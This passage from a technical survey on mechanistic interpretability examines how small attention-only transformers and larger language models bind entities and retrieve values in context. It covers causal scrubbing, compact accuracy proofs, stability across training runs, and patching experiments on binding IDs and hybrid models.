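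$$D = c + \sum_{a=1}^{h} \frac{N_a}{Z_a},$$

where $c$ is the constant contribution of the question mark's own embedding, $Z_a$ is the sum of the weights in head $a$, and $N_a$ is the weighted sum of what the tokens contribute to $D$. Both sums have one term per token. Now multiply by all the $Z_a$, which are positive and therefore do not change the sign:

$$P = D\, Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_h.$$

Expanding $P$ gives a sum of products, each involving at most $h$ tokens. Each token depends on at most one of the five choices, so each product depends on at most $h$ choices.

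Let $\chi$ be $+1$ for prompts where the answer is e52 and $-1$ where it is e61. If the model answers all 32 prompts correctly, $\chi P$ is always positive, and so is its sum over the prompts. But with four heads or fewer, every product in $P$ does not depend on at least one of the five choices. Reversing that choice changes the sign of $\chi$ and leaves the product unchanged, so the contributions cancel in pairs and the sum of $\chi P$ is zero. The model therefore gets at least one of the 32 prompts wrong.

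This also covers two-layer models whose second layer ignores the first layer's output. As Adhikari notes for a smaller model, layers that do not compose are equivalent to a single layer with all the heads side by side. For the entity-binding model, that would be one layer of four heads. If the model answers all 32 prompts correctly, its second layer must be using the first layer's output, and we could conclude this without examining any activations. The 8,000 random test prompts almost certainly do not include all 32, so the team would have to run the full set separately.

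### Why one layer can identify an indirect object

Adhikari's main result seems to suggest the opposite. A one-layer model with two heads and no MLPs solved a symbolic version of indirect-object identification with 100 per cent accuracy. Each prompt gives two of six names, repeats one and ends in a marker, and the model must return the name that was not repeated. A one-layer model with the same number of parameters in a single head gave both names a probability of about 0.5.

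The task can be solved without search by giving each name one point if it occurs in the first two places and subtracting one point if it occurs in the third. The name that occurs once then has one point, and the repeated name and the four absent names have none. A single head cannot do this, but a second head can do the subtraction. A single head's attention weights are all positive and it applies the same copying table everywhere, so if it raises the scores of the names in the first two places, it also raises the score of the repeated name in the third.

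The trained model does something similar. One head's output lies closest to the sum of the two names' directions. The other's lies closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's, though it also has a component along the sum. Adding the two outputs strengthens the correct name and largely cancels the other. Without position embeddings, accuracy was only about 70 per cent. The result is not evidence against a two-stage lookup, because no comparable sum of separate contributions can solve the family of 32 prompts.

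In Adhikari's two-layer model, removing the first layer's output from the second layer's values hurt accuracy almost as much as removing it from the queries, and far more than from the keys. The body of the 2026 ACL conference paper concludes that the model relies heavily on both Q- and V-composition, although the abstract says that it composes information primarily through query-key interactions. Adhikari suggests that training finds a solution with composition more easily than one that keeps two heads in separate subspaces. If so, the entity-binding model may have two stages partly because that solution is easier to learn.

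### Keeping only the circuit

An account of a circuit can be correct in every part and still leave out something necessary for the task. To test for completeness, researchers usually keep the proposed circuit, replace all other activations with their averages or with activations from other prompts, and measure how much of the performance remains.

The account of the entity-binding model gives all four heads a role, so we would have to test it by keeping specific connections rather than whole heads. Of the nine terms in each second-layer score, the account requires only the one with the address head on both sides. Of the nine paths to the logits, it requires only the two that run from the content head through a second-layer head. We would keep these, replace the other terms and paths with their averages, and check whether accuracy stays at 100 per cent. The team does not report accuracy under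 this test.

A plausible circuit can do badly on this test. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied how a pretrained model predicts argument names in a Python function's documentation. If a function takes `load`, `size` and `file`, and the documentation has already described the first two, the next name should be `file`. They traced a circuit with three levels of composition, including one head that does different jobs at different places in the prompt and another that derives positions from the fact that heads cannot attend to later tokens. They believed they had identified most of the core mechanism, but the circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance.

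The docstring model was trained on real text and has many more heads, any of which could contribute a little. The entity-binding model has only four heads, so there are fewer places for a contribution to go unnoticed. Still, the docstring circuit is a reason not to assume that a convincing diagram is complete, even when a model has no MLPs.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests an account in more detail. Under the account, each activation depends only on certain features of the input. If this is right, replacing an activation with one from any other prompt where those features are the same should not change the model's behaviour. The method makes all these replacements together and measures the remaining performance. Each component that reads an activation gets its own copy, so the keys and the values can receive different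 replacements.

Take the original example prompt, in which the question is r3 e17 ? and the answer is e52. At the comma after e52, and at the question mark, the replacements would be as follows:

| Activation | Read by | The other prompt must agree on | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address head, comma | keys | e17 and r3 | the comma after e17 r3 e83 |
| Content head, comma | keys | nothing | the comma after e29 r5 e11 |
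| Address head, comma | values | nothing | the comma after e40 r8 e02 |
| Content head, comma | values | e52 | the comma after e66 r2 e52 |
| Address head, question mark | queries | r3 and e17 | another prompt that asks r3 e17 ? |
| Content head, question mark | queries | nothing | a prompt that asks r6 e71 ? |

The other four commas get replacements under the same rules, each from its own set of prompts. The second layer then works on input combined from unrelated prompts, but the account predicts that the model will still answer e52. Suitable sources are easy to find because, if all combinations are equally common, the test set contains about 52 commas for each pair of entity and relation, 520 for each value and eight prompts for each question.

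The last row tests a possibility that the reported experiments do not rule out. If the second layer takes the queried entity from the content head, the patched query combines r3 with e71. The model can then match only the relation, and under uniform sampling its accuracy should fall to about three quarters. A stricter version would test whether the second layer can use the additive code by assembling each address from the fitted entity part of one source and the relation part of another.

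Published circuits do not always pass this test. When a Redwood researcher scrubbed the best-known circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 26 heads, the model kept about half of its original logit difference on average, and only 22 per cent under a stricter reading of the circuit, with large variation between prompts. Passing the test is informative only if the account is specific, because an account in which every feature of the prompt is relevant leaves nothing to replace and passes automatically.

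### Proving accuracy from the weights

A proof covers all prompts, while scrubbing and ablation measure performance only on a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of attention-only models to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head models to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

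The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. When a number is larger by 1, its score rises by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The order of the numbers has very little effect on the attention.

The simplest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy but takes around $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof treats attention, copying and the direct path separately, and considers only sequences with at most three different numbers. It guarantees 95.31 per cent accuracy with about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer. Proofs that use more of the explanation are even shorter, at about $2^{21}$ operations, but one of them guarantees only 70.2 per cent accuracy.

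The guarantees weaken because a proof must allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues compare such a proof to an ablation that sets everything unexplained to the values that would hurt the model most. In an ordinary ablation, setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero left average accuracy practically unchanged, but a proof still has to bound the harm that part could do on any input. Even if many small unexplained terms are each harmless in practice, their worst cases can add up and make the bound useless. Gross and colleagues regard this accumulation of structureless error as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

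The entity-binding model has some $10^{25}$ five-fact prompts, too many to run, so a proof would have to use the circuit. It would bound the smallest margin between a full match and a half match over all questions, positions and values, then bound the attention that up to seven distractors can take, and finally check that every value raises its own logit enough to make it the largest. The reported mean margin of 103 doesn't provide the first bound, because a single combination of facts could have a much smaller margin. The second layer makes the proof harder because any uncertainty about the first layer's attention affects the second layer's queries, keys and values together.

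### Predicting failures

An account of a mechanism should also let us predict when it will fail. The circuit in GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by picking the name that is not repeated, so repeating that name in an extra sentence should cause errors. With the extra sentence, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent without it. This is a modest success, because the researchers thought they could have found the same weakness by trial and error.

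An experiment with much smaller attention-only models shows more clearly how to predict a model's behavior from its weights. The models had one or two layers with four heads each, and learned to continue sequences made of a six-letter block repeated four times. The one-layer model used keys that blend each token with the previous one, which lets a single layer do induction. In both models, the direct path from the embedding to the output lowered the logit of the current letter. This usually helps, since random blocks rarely have the same letter twice in a row, but it implies that the models should do badly on blocks such as AABBCC. Their loss on such sequences was 2.31, compared with 1.24 for the one-layer model and 1.40 for the two-layer model on ordinary sequences.

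The analysis also predicted that the models would differ on sequences unlike those in training. After twelve different letters, the two-layer model should repeat the first six and the one-layer model the last six. The two-layer model had a loss of 0.73 on the predicted continuation and 6.42 on the other. The one-layer model's loss was also lower on its predicted continuation, but only slightly, at 0.73 compared with 0.99. The two models had similar losses on ordinary sequences, so a standard test set would not have revealed the difference.

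The account of the entity-binding model also makes predictions of this kind. Suppose we keep the query r3 e17 ? but replace the fact e17 r3 e52 with an unrelated one. No address matches the query fully, and the best partial matches are e08 r3 e61 and e17 r9 e24. The model should answer e61 or e24, often with high confidence, because nothing in the circuit detects that a fact is missing.

Adding a comma at the start of the prompt would test how the address head finds its tokens, because it moves every fact one position to the right. If the head always attends to the first two positions in each block of four, it will collect the wrong tokens for every fact, and accuracy should fall to about one in six. If it recognises entities and relations by their embeddings, most answers should still be correct.

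## Whether other training runs and larger tasks give the same circuit

All of these tests used one trained network. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same task could reach the same perfect score with a different circuit. A larger version of the task could also produce a circuit that is harder to recognise.

### Stable roles and changing heads

Swapping the weights of two heads in the same layer doesn't change any prediction, because the model adds their outputs. Whether the address head is first or second in its layer is therefore due to chance, and runs that differ only in this way have the same circuit. To compare runs, we have to match heads by where they attend, what they copy and which later heads use the result.

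Other differences between runs are real. For example, another run on the entity-binding task might build each address at E2 instead of at the comma, and so need no content head. *Investigating Relational Composition* describes only one run, so we do not know how often training produces this alternative.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how consistently attention heads recur across training runs of small language models. They trained 26 architectures, about half of them attention-only, 50 times each (five times for the largest). For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each of the other runs, and averaged these similarities. In an eight-layer model with MLPs, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that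 also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads more stable in all the attention-only models and usually left prediction error almost unchanged.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which suggests that different heads can supply later layers with similar information. But Bali and colleagues measured similarity differently for the stream and the heads, so the figures are not directly comparable. Two heads with the same attention pattern may also copy different information.

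*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compares independently trained models to find what they have in common. Three one-layer transformers learned sequences of four symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. Their weights had almost no similarity, yet in each model, three of the 64 dimensions of the hidden state were enough for full accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. These three-dimensional subspaces were nearly perpendicular across models but encoded almost the same information, with a correlation of about 0.99 after the best linear matching.

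That agreement is nearly unavoidable, because the models only have to distinguish four symbols, and four points span at most three dimensions around their average. Schiffman's experiment on modular addition is more informative, since that task has many solutions. All three models learned to add by rotation, but they used different sets of rotations.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, explain how such differences can arise in attention-only models. For a class of tasks that includes lookup in lists, they identify a small set of weight patterns and prove that training that starts in this set stays there. They also observe, but do not prove, that training that starts outside the set approaches it. Several circuits for the same task can compete within the set. In their simplified setting, the initial weights determine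 which one the model learns, with sharp boundaries between the regions of initial weights that lead to each circuit.

### Six runs of a key-value task

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, an unreviewed report by one author, compares six training runs on a task close to the entity-binding problem. The model has to return `cedar` for this prompt:

`Mara amber ; Ivo cedar ; Sera linen ; Q Ivo ->`

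The task has 16 keys and 16 values. The model has two layers with two heads each, like the entity-binding model, but it also has MLPs and its width is only 64. Three runs trained on three-pair prompts for 150 epochs (passes through the training data). The other three followed a curriculum that began with two-pair prompts and used only three-pair prompts from epoch 61. Within each group, the runs differed only in their random seed.

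All six models answered every test prompt correctly. On prompts with four pairs, more than any in training, they scored between 98.0 and 100 per cent. The author gave each head a routing score for attending to the right place and a copying score for passing on what is there, and also removed each head in turn. The table shows the highest-scoring heads and the head whose removal did the most damage:

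| Run | Routing | Copying | Most damaging removal | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, seed 0 | layer 2, head 1 | layer 2, head 1 | layer 1, head 0 | 80.7 |
| Curriculum, seed 1 | layer 2, head 1 | layer 2, head 1 | layer 1, head 0 | 44.6 |
| Curriculum, seed 2 | layer 2, head 0 | layer 2, head 0 | layer 2, head 0 | 78.7 |
| No curriculum, seed 0 | layer 2, head 0 | layer 2, head 1 | layer 1, head 0 | 69.8 |
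| No curriculum, seed 1 | layer 2, head 0 | layer 2, head 0 | layer 1, head 0 | 72.9 |
| No curriculum, seed 2 | layer 2, head 0 | layer 2, head 0 | layer 1, head 1 | 68.3 |

The retrieval head is in the second layer in every run. The author considers this the most stable part of the mechanism, but it is also the part the architecture comes closest to forcing. Every prompt ends with the same symbol (an arrow, or a question mark in the entity-binding task), so only a second-layer head can use the question to choose where to attend from that position. The author also acknowledges that four heads leave few places for a two-stage computation.

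The upstream head varies more, but the change from head 0 to head 1 in the last row is only a change of label. Two differences remain after relabelling. In the third curriculum run, the model depended most on the second-layer head that routes and copies, so the first layer had no comparable bottleneck. In the first run without a curriculum, one second-layer head had the best routing score and the other had the best copying score. A single head had the best score on both in each of the other five runs.

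The runs also differed in when each ability appeared. The author dated accuracy from the first checkpoint where it reached 90 per cent on validation prompts, and the internal measures from the first where they reached 0.85 overall and at least 0.75 on every family of prompts:

| Run | Accuracy | Copying | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, seed 0 | 28 | 31 | 114 |
| Curriculum, seed 1 | 15 | 36 | 31 |
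| Curriculum, seed 2 | 37 | 62 | never |
| No curriculum, seed 0 | 12 | 93 | 122 |
| No curriculum, seed 1 | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| No curriculum, seed 2 | 20 | 17 | 131 |

Across runs, accuracy passed its threshold between epochs 12 and 37, copying between epochs 1 and 93, and routing between epochs 17 and 131. The order also varied between runs. Slightly different thresholds gave almost the same epochs. The run that never passed the routing threshold still ended with a score of 0.919, so it must have fallen short on at least one family of prompts. In the first run without a curriculum, the model answered well 110 epochs before its routing score passed the threshold. The author therefore treats these epochs as marking when a measure becomes clean, which may be long after the model starts to use the computation.

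The author also tested whether the models represent the matching slot, that is, which pair in the prompt contains the queried key. Probes read the queried key and the selected value almost perfectly, but their average score for the slot was only 0.46 with the curriculum and 0.53 without it. The slot failed the probe threshold in all six runs but passed a causal test in four, including all three with the curriculum. This is the reverse of the result for the digit-finding model, where probes could read a quotient that the output did not use.

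The author concludes that the models use the slot but spread it over many directions. A simpler explanation is that attention can select a pair without writing the pair's place in the prompt into any vector. These models encode positions by rotating queries and keys, which leaves the values unchanged. When a head copies `cedar`, the copy contains no direct trace of the slot, so a probe may detect little. The report does not describe how the causal test changes the slot, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

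### Chained lookups

A task with several lookups allows more varied circuits. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Mușat trained models to follow chains of pairs. If the prompt contains CD, BC and AB and then asks about A, the model has to go from A to B to C to D. The symbols are new random vectors in every prompt.

Three 12-layer models with one head per layer learned this three-step task. Their mean squared error was below 0.01, compared with about 1 for always answering with zeros. In each model, only four heads helped solve the task. The first always linked the two symbols of a pair, like the previous-token head in an induction circuit, but the rest of the circuit differed greatly between models.

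None of the models used the smallest possible circuit, which has only three heads. One way to do the task with three is as follows:

1. The first head copies the first symbol of each pair to the second symbol, so the ends of the pairs hold AB, BC and CD.
2. The second head makes each position attend to the pair that begins with its own symbol. The end of AB picks up C, the end of BC picks up D, and the question A picks up B.
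3. The question now holds B. The third head attends from there to the end of BC and copies D.

To check the circuits, Muşat replaced the attention maps with handmade ones. Each useful head put all its weight on the expected position, and the other heads attended uniformly or only to the current position. The error stayed below 0.05. Disabling another useful connection raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89, except for the first head, where it rose only to between 0.05 and 0.1. That exception fits K-composition, because with handmade maps, where the later heads attend no longer depends on the first head's output.

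The three-head scheme is efficient because the second head joins neighbouring links in parallel. The number of layers can therefore grow much more slowly than the number of lookups $D$. Muşat proves a lower bound from two assumptions: a position can attend to another only if they already share some information, and it then receives everything stored there. Before the first layer, each position holds two pieces of information, its symbol and the location of its pair. If we arrange these pieces along the chain, each position holds a continuous stretch of at most $3^t + 1$ pieces after $t$ layers. The answer requires a stretch of at least $2D+1$, so

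$$t \ge \log_3(2D).$$

The same argument gives a slightly stronger bound. The question is at one end of the chain, so only growth in one direction brings it closer to the answer. After $t$ layers it can reach $(3^t - 1)/2$ pieces ahead, and the answer is $2D$ pieces ahead, which gives

$$t \ge \log_3(4D + 1).$$

For one lookup, the first bound gives a minimum of one layer and the second gives a minimum of two, as in induction. For three lookups, the second bound gives a minimum of three layers, the number used in the scheme above. Neither bound covers every mechanism. The one-layer dictionary construction by Hampe and colleagues violates the first assumption because it copies a description of the whole prompt without matching anything first.

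Training does not always find a solution. Muşat's models learned the task only if they also had to output the intermediate symbols. All 64 models that had to output only the final symbol failed, including some with eight layers. A 24-layer model without MLPs was trained with the intermediate symbols on chains of four lookups. It first learned an induction circuit, then added heads that reused it for the later steps.

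Training can also produce a slower circuit that does one lookup after another, so the depth it needs grows in proportion to the number of lookups. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports causal interventions that point to such a circuit. Changing the first intermediate entity had the strongest effect in the first layer, and changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers.

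### A pointer model that became hard to read

Muşat could find the circuits by looking at attention maps because the useful heads had clear patterns. Two posts from June 2026 on a personal site describe a model whose heads lost such clear patterns as its task grew. The prompt contains a memory of bits followed by a binary address, and the model must output the bit at that address. The posts belong to *Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*, a series whose 112-page monograph gives the fuller account. The posts do not give the memory sizes.

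With a small memory, a two-layer model solved the task in the expected way. One layer gathered the address, and the next put almost all its attention on the addressed cell. With a larger memory, the two-layer model failed. Widening it or training it longer didn't help, but adding a third layer did. *attention is a learned pointer dereference* explains that two layers cannot build a sharp enough query.

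However, two layers can in principle solve the task at any memory size. Suppose the first layer weights the address bits in proportion to 1, 2, 4 and so on. Its output then encodes the address as a number $a$. If the model learns position embeddings that give cell $j$ a key containing $j$ and $j^2$, the second layer can compute the score

$$s_j = 2aj - j^2 = a^2 - (a-j)^2,$$

which is highest at the addressed cell. Large weights can make the attention as sharp as necessary, within the limits of numerical precision. The failure was therefore more likely a failure of training than a limit on what two layers can represent.

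In the deeper model, attention at the output position barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses. To check that the model was still reading the right cell, the author flipped individual memory bits. *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* reports that flipping the addressed bit changed the output to the new value about 99.5 per cent of the time, while flipping any other bit changed the output only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

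The flip test shows what the model computes but not how, because a flipped prompt is another valid prompt, and any model with near-perfect accuracy on all prompts will pass. To find how the model retrieves the bit, the author flipped the addressed bit and then patched in the original residual stream at one layer and position at a time. This traced a path from the addressed cell to the output position across the layers. The results contradicted two of the author's hypotheses, that one particular layer refines the lookup and that the heads divide the addresses among themselves. The post gives no figures for the patching experiment, so we cannot tell how complete the recovered path is.

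### Why attention weight misstates what a head transfers

An attention map shows which position a head reads, but after the first layer that position may contain information from elsewhere, as the commas do in the entity-binding model. In the pointer model, an earlier layer could move the addressed bit to another position, and the final query could then retrieve it without attending to the original cell.

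The attention weight also leaves out the size and direction of the vector that the head copies. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include both. Write $\tilde v_j = W_{OV} x_j$ for what a head would copy from position $j$ at full attention. The contribution of that position to the head's output $h_i$ is

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert h_i \rVert}\, \cos(h_i, \tilde v_j).$$

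The contributions add up to one, and a negative contribution means that the position's part of the output points against the final output. If a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to a vector of length 0.1 and 10 per cent to a perpendicular vector of length 5, the two parts of the output have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the first position contributes only about 3 per cent.

Cunningham and Cirone compared this measure with simpler ones in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens by each measure, set the copied vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and raw attention did worst. The comparison left out tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning, such as the start-of-text token, because removing them harms the predictions disproportionately.

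Even a large contribution need not affect the answer, because it may point in a direction that does not distinguish the possible outputs. For a lookup, we can measure each position's effect on the logit difference directly. If $u_1$ and $u_0$ are the rows of $W_U$ for the outputs 1 and 0, a final-layer head adds

$$A_{ij}\,(u_1 - u_0)^T \tilde v_j$$

to that difference from position $j$ (leaving aside any final layer normalisation).

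Suppose that a single head reads the bits directly from their cells, with attention weights that do not depend on the bits. Each cell then pushes the output toward its own bit with a strength equal to its weight. To be right for every memory, the head must give the addressed cell more weight than all the other cells together, since they could all hold the opposite bit. A pointer model whose attention is too diffuse to meet this condition must work another way, such as by moving the bit earlier or by combining several heads so that the contributions from the other cells cancel.

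A head can be important without having the expected attention pattern. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) studied a model with several second-layer heads and measured how much more each head attended to the correct item than to the others. One head had a low score, but removing it caused a large drop in performance, while removing any other single head had little effect.

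## The same two stages in language models

To say where Bob lives after reading "Alice lives in Paris; Bob lives in London", a language model must solve the same problem as the entity-binding model. But it has learned from ordinary text, and its MLPs and many layers allow solutions that a two-layer attention-only model cannot implement. Only experiments can show whether the language model also stores an address beside each value and later matches a query against that address.

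### Labels that tie a pair together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked mainly with a LLaMA model of about 30 billion parameters. A typical prompt said that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model attaches the same abstract label, which they call a binding ID, to a person and that person's country. To answer a question about Alice, it looks for the country with her label.

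They first replaced the activations at Alice's country, in every layer, with those at a country in another prompt. The model now favoured the new country when asked about Alice, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. When they replaced the activations at both Alice and her country, the model linked the new person to the new country and had no clear preference when asked about Alice.

Next they tested whether the label is a separate vector. If it is, the activation at country $a$ in pair $k$ should be a sum:

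$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k).$$

Averaging over many prompts removes the part that depends on the country, so the mean activation at the second country minus the mean at the first gives $b(1) - b(0)$. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their labels. The same procedure works for people:

| Labels exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
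|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries | 0% | 3% |
| people | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

The prompt contains two countries, so accuracy near zero means the model was giving the other person's answer. The last row is the most convincing evidence, because the two exchanges should cancel out and did. Replacing the estimated differences with random vectors left accuracy at 97 per cent or higher.

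This sum, which differs from the one in the entity-binding model's address, combines a value with the label that ties it to its partner. Similarly, the residual stream at a comma contains the content head's output plus the address head's. The label is more like "first pair" or "second pair" than a description of the partner, because one difference vector works for any names.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) also found that models track the right entity by its position. They compared a language model with fine-tuned versions of it, including ones trained on mathematics, and found largely the same circuit in all of them. The fine-tuned versions did better mainly because they handled the positional information better.

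*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes both stages. The model gives each character, object and state an ordering ID, which records whether it is the first or second of its type. The model stores one copy of the ID at the same token as the information to be retrieved, and carries another copy to the token that needs this information. An attention head matches the two copies and brings the information forward. The entity-binding circuit works the same way, except that it uses a description instead of an ordering ID.

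Feng and Steinhardt found that moving the activations to other positions hardly affected the answers, which seems to contradict this. But they changed the positions only after the model had computed the activations. By then, the model could already have stored a label such as "second pair" in a token's activations, and the label would move with them.

### Three ways to find an entry

The evidence for ordering IDs came mostly from prompts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of entities and tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A short version of their main experiment has four pairs:

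- The original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves.
- The donor prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves.

They copied the residual stream at the last token from the donor run into the original run, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on how the copied vector identifies an entry:

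| Route | What the vector identifies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| positional | the second pair | jam |
| lexical (by content) | the pair containing Ann | ale |
| reflexive (by direct pointer) | the token "pie" | pie |
| no effect | – | tea |

In Gemma-2-2B, the positional route determined nearly all answers when it pointed to the first or last of 20 groups, but only about 20 per cent when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, so the model seems to represent middle positions only roughly. The content and pointer routes are more precise and take over for those positions.

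Word order affects which of these two the model uses. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" the activations at "Tim" cannot contain information from "tea". A model asked who loves tea therefore cannot find "Tim" by looking for a stored "tea", and must first find "tea" in the list, where it can pick up a pointer to "Tim". When the answer comes last in its group, as E2 does in the lookup task, the model mostly uses content.

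The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the copied vector might already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the donor's answer to "cod", which does not occur in the original prompt. Patching at the same layer no longer produced the donor's answer, but patching one layer later did. The vector at the earlier layer must therefore have held a pointer to a token that was missing from the original prompt.

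They then modelled the logit of entry $i$ as a sum of three terms:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the three routes select. The positional term is a bell curve whose width depends on $i_P$, and the other two terms each raise a single entry. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.95. A purely positional model scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every entry the same probability. The fit is to averages over 150 patches for each combination of entries, so it may predict individual answers less well.

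### Changing the stored address

Patching the last token changes what the model looks for. To change what it has stored, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used prompts such as "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q. Which box is the ball in?" The donor prompt put the ball in box A and the pen in box Q. They copied the activations at the letters A and Q into the original run. This kept each letter and its position the same but changed the stored information about its object. A model that matches by content should now answer A instead of Q.

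Gemma-2-2B did so about as often as it used content in the last-token experiment. The stored information mattered in layers 12 to 19. This experiment is the closest equivalent in a language model to relocating an address in the entity-binding model, with the added advantage that it exchanges two addresses.

Attention knockouts show where the query comes from. In layers 11 to 16, blocking attention from the last token to the object named in the question reduced accuracy from 98 to 37 per cent. Blocking attention from that object to everything in the list left accuracy at 90 per cent when the answer came after the object in its group, so the model can build a content query from the question alone. When the answer came before the object, blocking attention only to the matching object and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6 per cent, as we would expect if the pointer needs an extra lookup.

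*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the stored information more precisely. It divides retrieval into carrying, matching and copying. If a prompt contains "Anna Oslo" and later "Anna", carrying brings "Anna" to the position of "Oslo", matching selects that position, and copying transmits "Oslo". Carrying is the first stage of an induction circuit, and matching and copying make up the second.

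Most of their models are hybrids, which combine ordinary attention layers with cheaper ones. Some of the cheaper layers are recurrent and compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size. Others use sliding-window attention, which can see only the last few tokens. Cheng and colleagues disrupted carrying at the value's position, then restored the original key, value or query inside the next full attention layer. They measured the logit of the correct value minus that of a distractor:

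| Model | Loss from disruption | Gain from restoring key | From restoring value | From restoring query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent hybrid, 79M parameters | 2.71 | 2.68 | at most 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent hybrid, 318M parameters | 2.22 | 1.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The 318M model retrieves in two attention layers, and its gain is the sum over both. In the 79M model, a control using a key at another position lowered the margin by a further 1.34.

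The contrast between key and value is strong evidence that the preceding token helps select a position and adds little to what the model copies from it. The query control is weaker evidence because the disruption was at the value's position, so the query was probably still intact and restoring it could hardly help.

An address sometimes needs more than one preceding token. In "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome", both cities follow "chose", so the address must also include the name. Cheng and colleagues studied this in a small model with one layer that writes addresses and one that reads them. Each record had a name and a word from some category. When they blocked the writing layer's access to the name, the model mainly retrieved the wrong record within the right category. When they blocked its access to the word, the model mainly retrieved a record from another category. With the name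 blocked, restoring the original keys repaired retrieval, but restoring the original values did not. The result shows that the model uses both parts, but not that it stores them as a sum.

### Changing the query

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) examined how hybrid models build the query in *Who Asks, Who Answers*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight entries, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The model repeats a pattern of three linear-attention layers (a form of recurrent layer) followed by one ordinary attention layer. The right answer first becomes available at layer 19, an ordinary attention layer that they call the reader.

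They tested each block in two ways. To remove a block, they set the output of its linear attention to zero but kept its MLPs. To transplant one, they took its output at the last token from a prompt with the same dictionary but a different question. Two blocks stood out:

| Block | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention to correct entry after removal | Donor's answer after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
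| Layers 0–2 | 1% | 0.06 | 0% |
| Layers 16–18 | 100% | 0.06 | 99% |

In the intact model, the reader gives the correct entry 0.83 of its attention.

Layers 16 to 18, which Zeng and colleagues call the Address block, build the query rather than the addresses stored with the entries. When they computed the query without this block and kept the normal keys, the reader favoured the right entry in only about half of the prompts. When they kept the normal query and computed the keys without the block, it favoured the right entry every time. This transplant is like the query swap that would test the entity-binding model, and its result is what a two-stage account predicts.

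However, the two prompts had the same dictionary in the same order, so the answer would be the same whether the transplanted vector identified the entry by its key, its place or its value. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed their prompts to separate these possibilities.

For this task, the earliest block only re-encodes each token's identity. Zeng and colleagues changed "apple=red" to "apple=yellow", then restored the block's original output for "red". The model answered "red" in 98 per cent of cases, and in every case when they restored just the input embedding. Retrieval accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they replaced the whole block with a fitted linear map that processes each token separately. The block therefore does not need to move information between tokens, so it is not the equivalent of the address head at the comma. The experiments do not show which layers bring a key's identity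 to its value.

### What hybrid models can tell us

A recurrent layer can do work that an ordinary transformer must do with attention, including retrieval. Cheng and colleagues varied the strength of the recurrent state in a small model with one recurrent and one attention layer. With a weak state, the model depended on carrying and its recall accuracy was 93 per cent. With the strongest state, accuracy was 98 per cent but carrying had no effect, because the recurrent layer retrieved the answer from its own state. A hybrid's correct answer is therefore not evidence that it uses a two-stage circuit.

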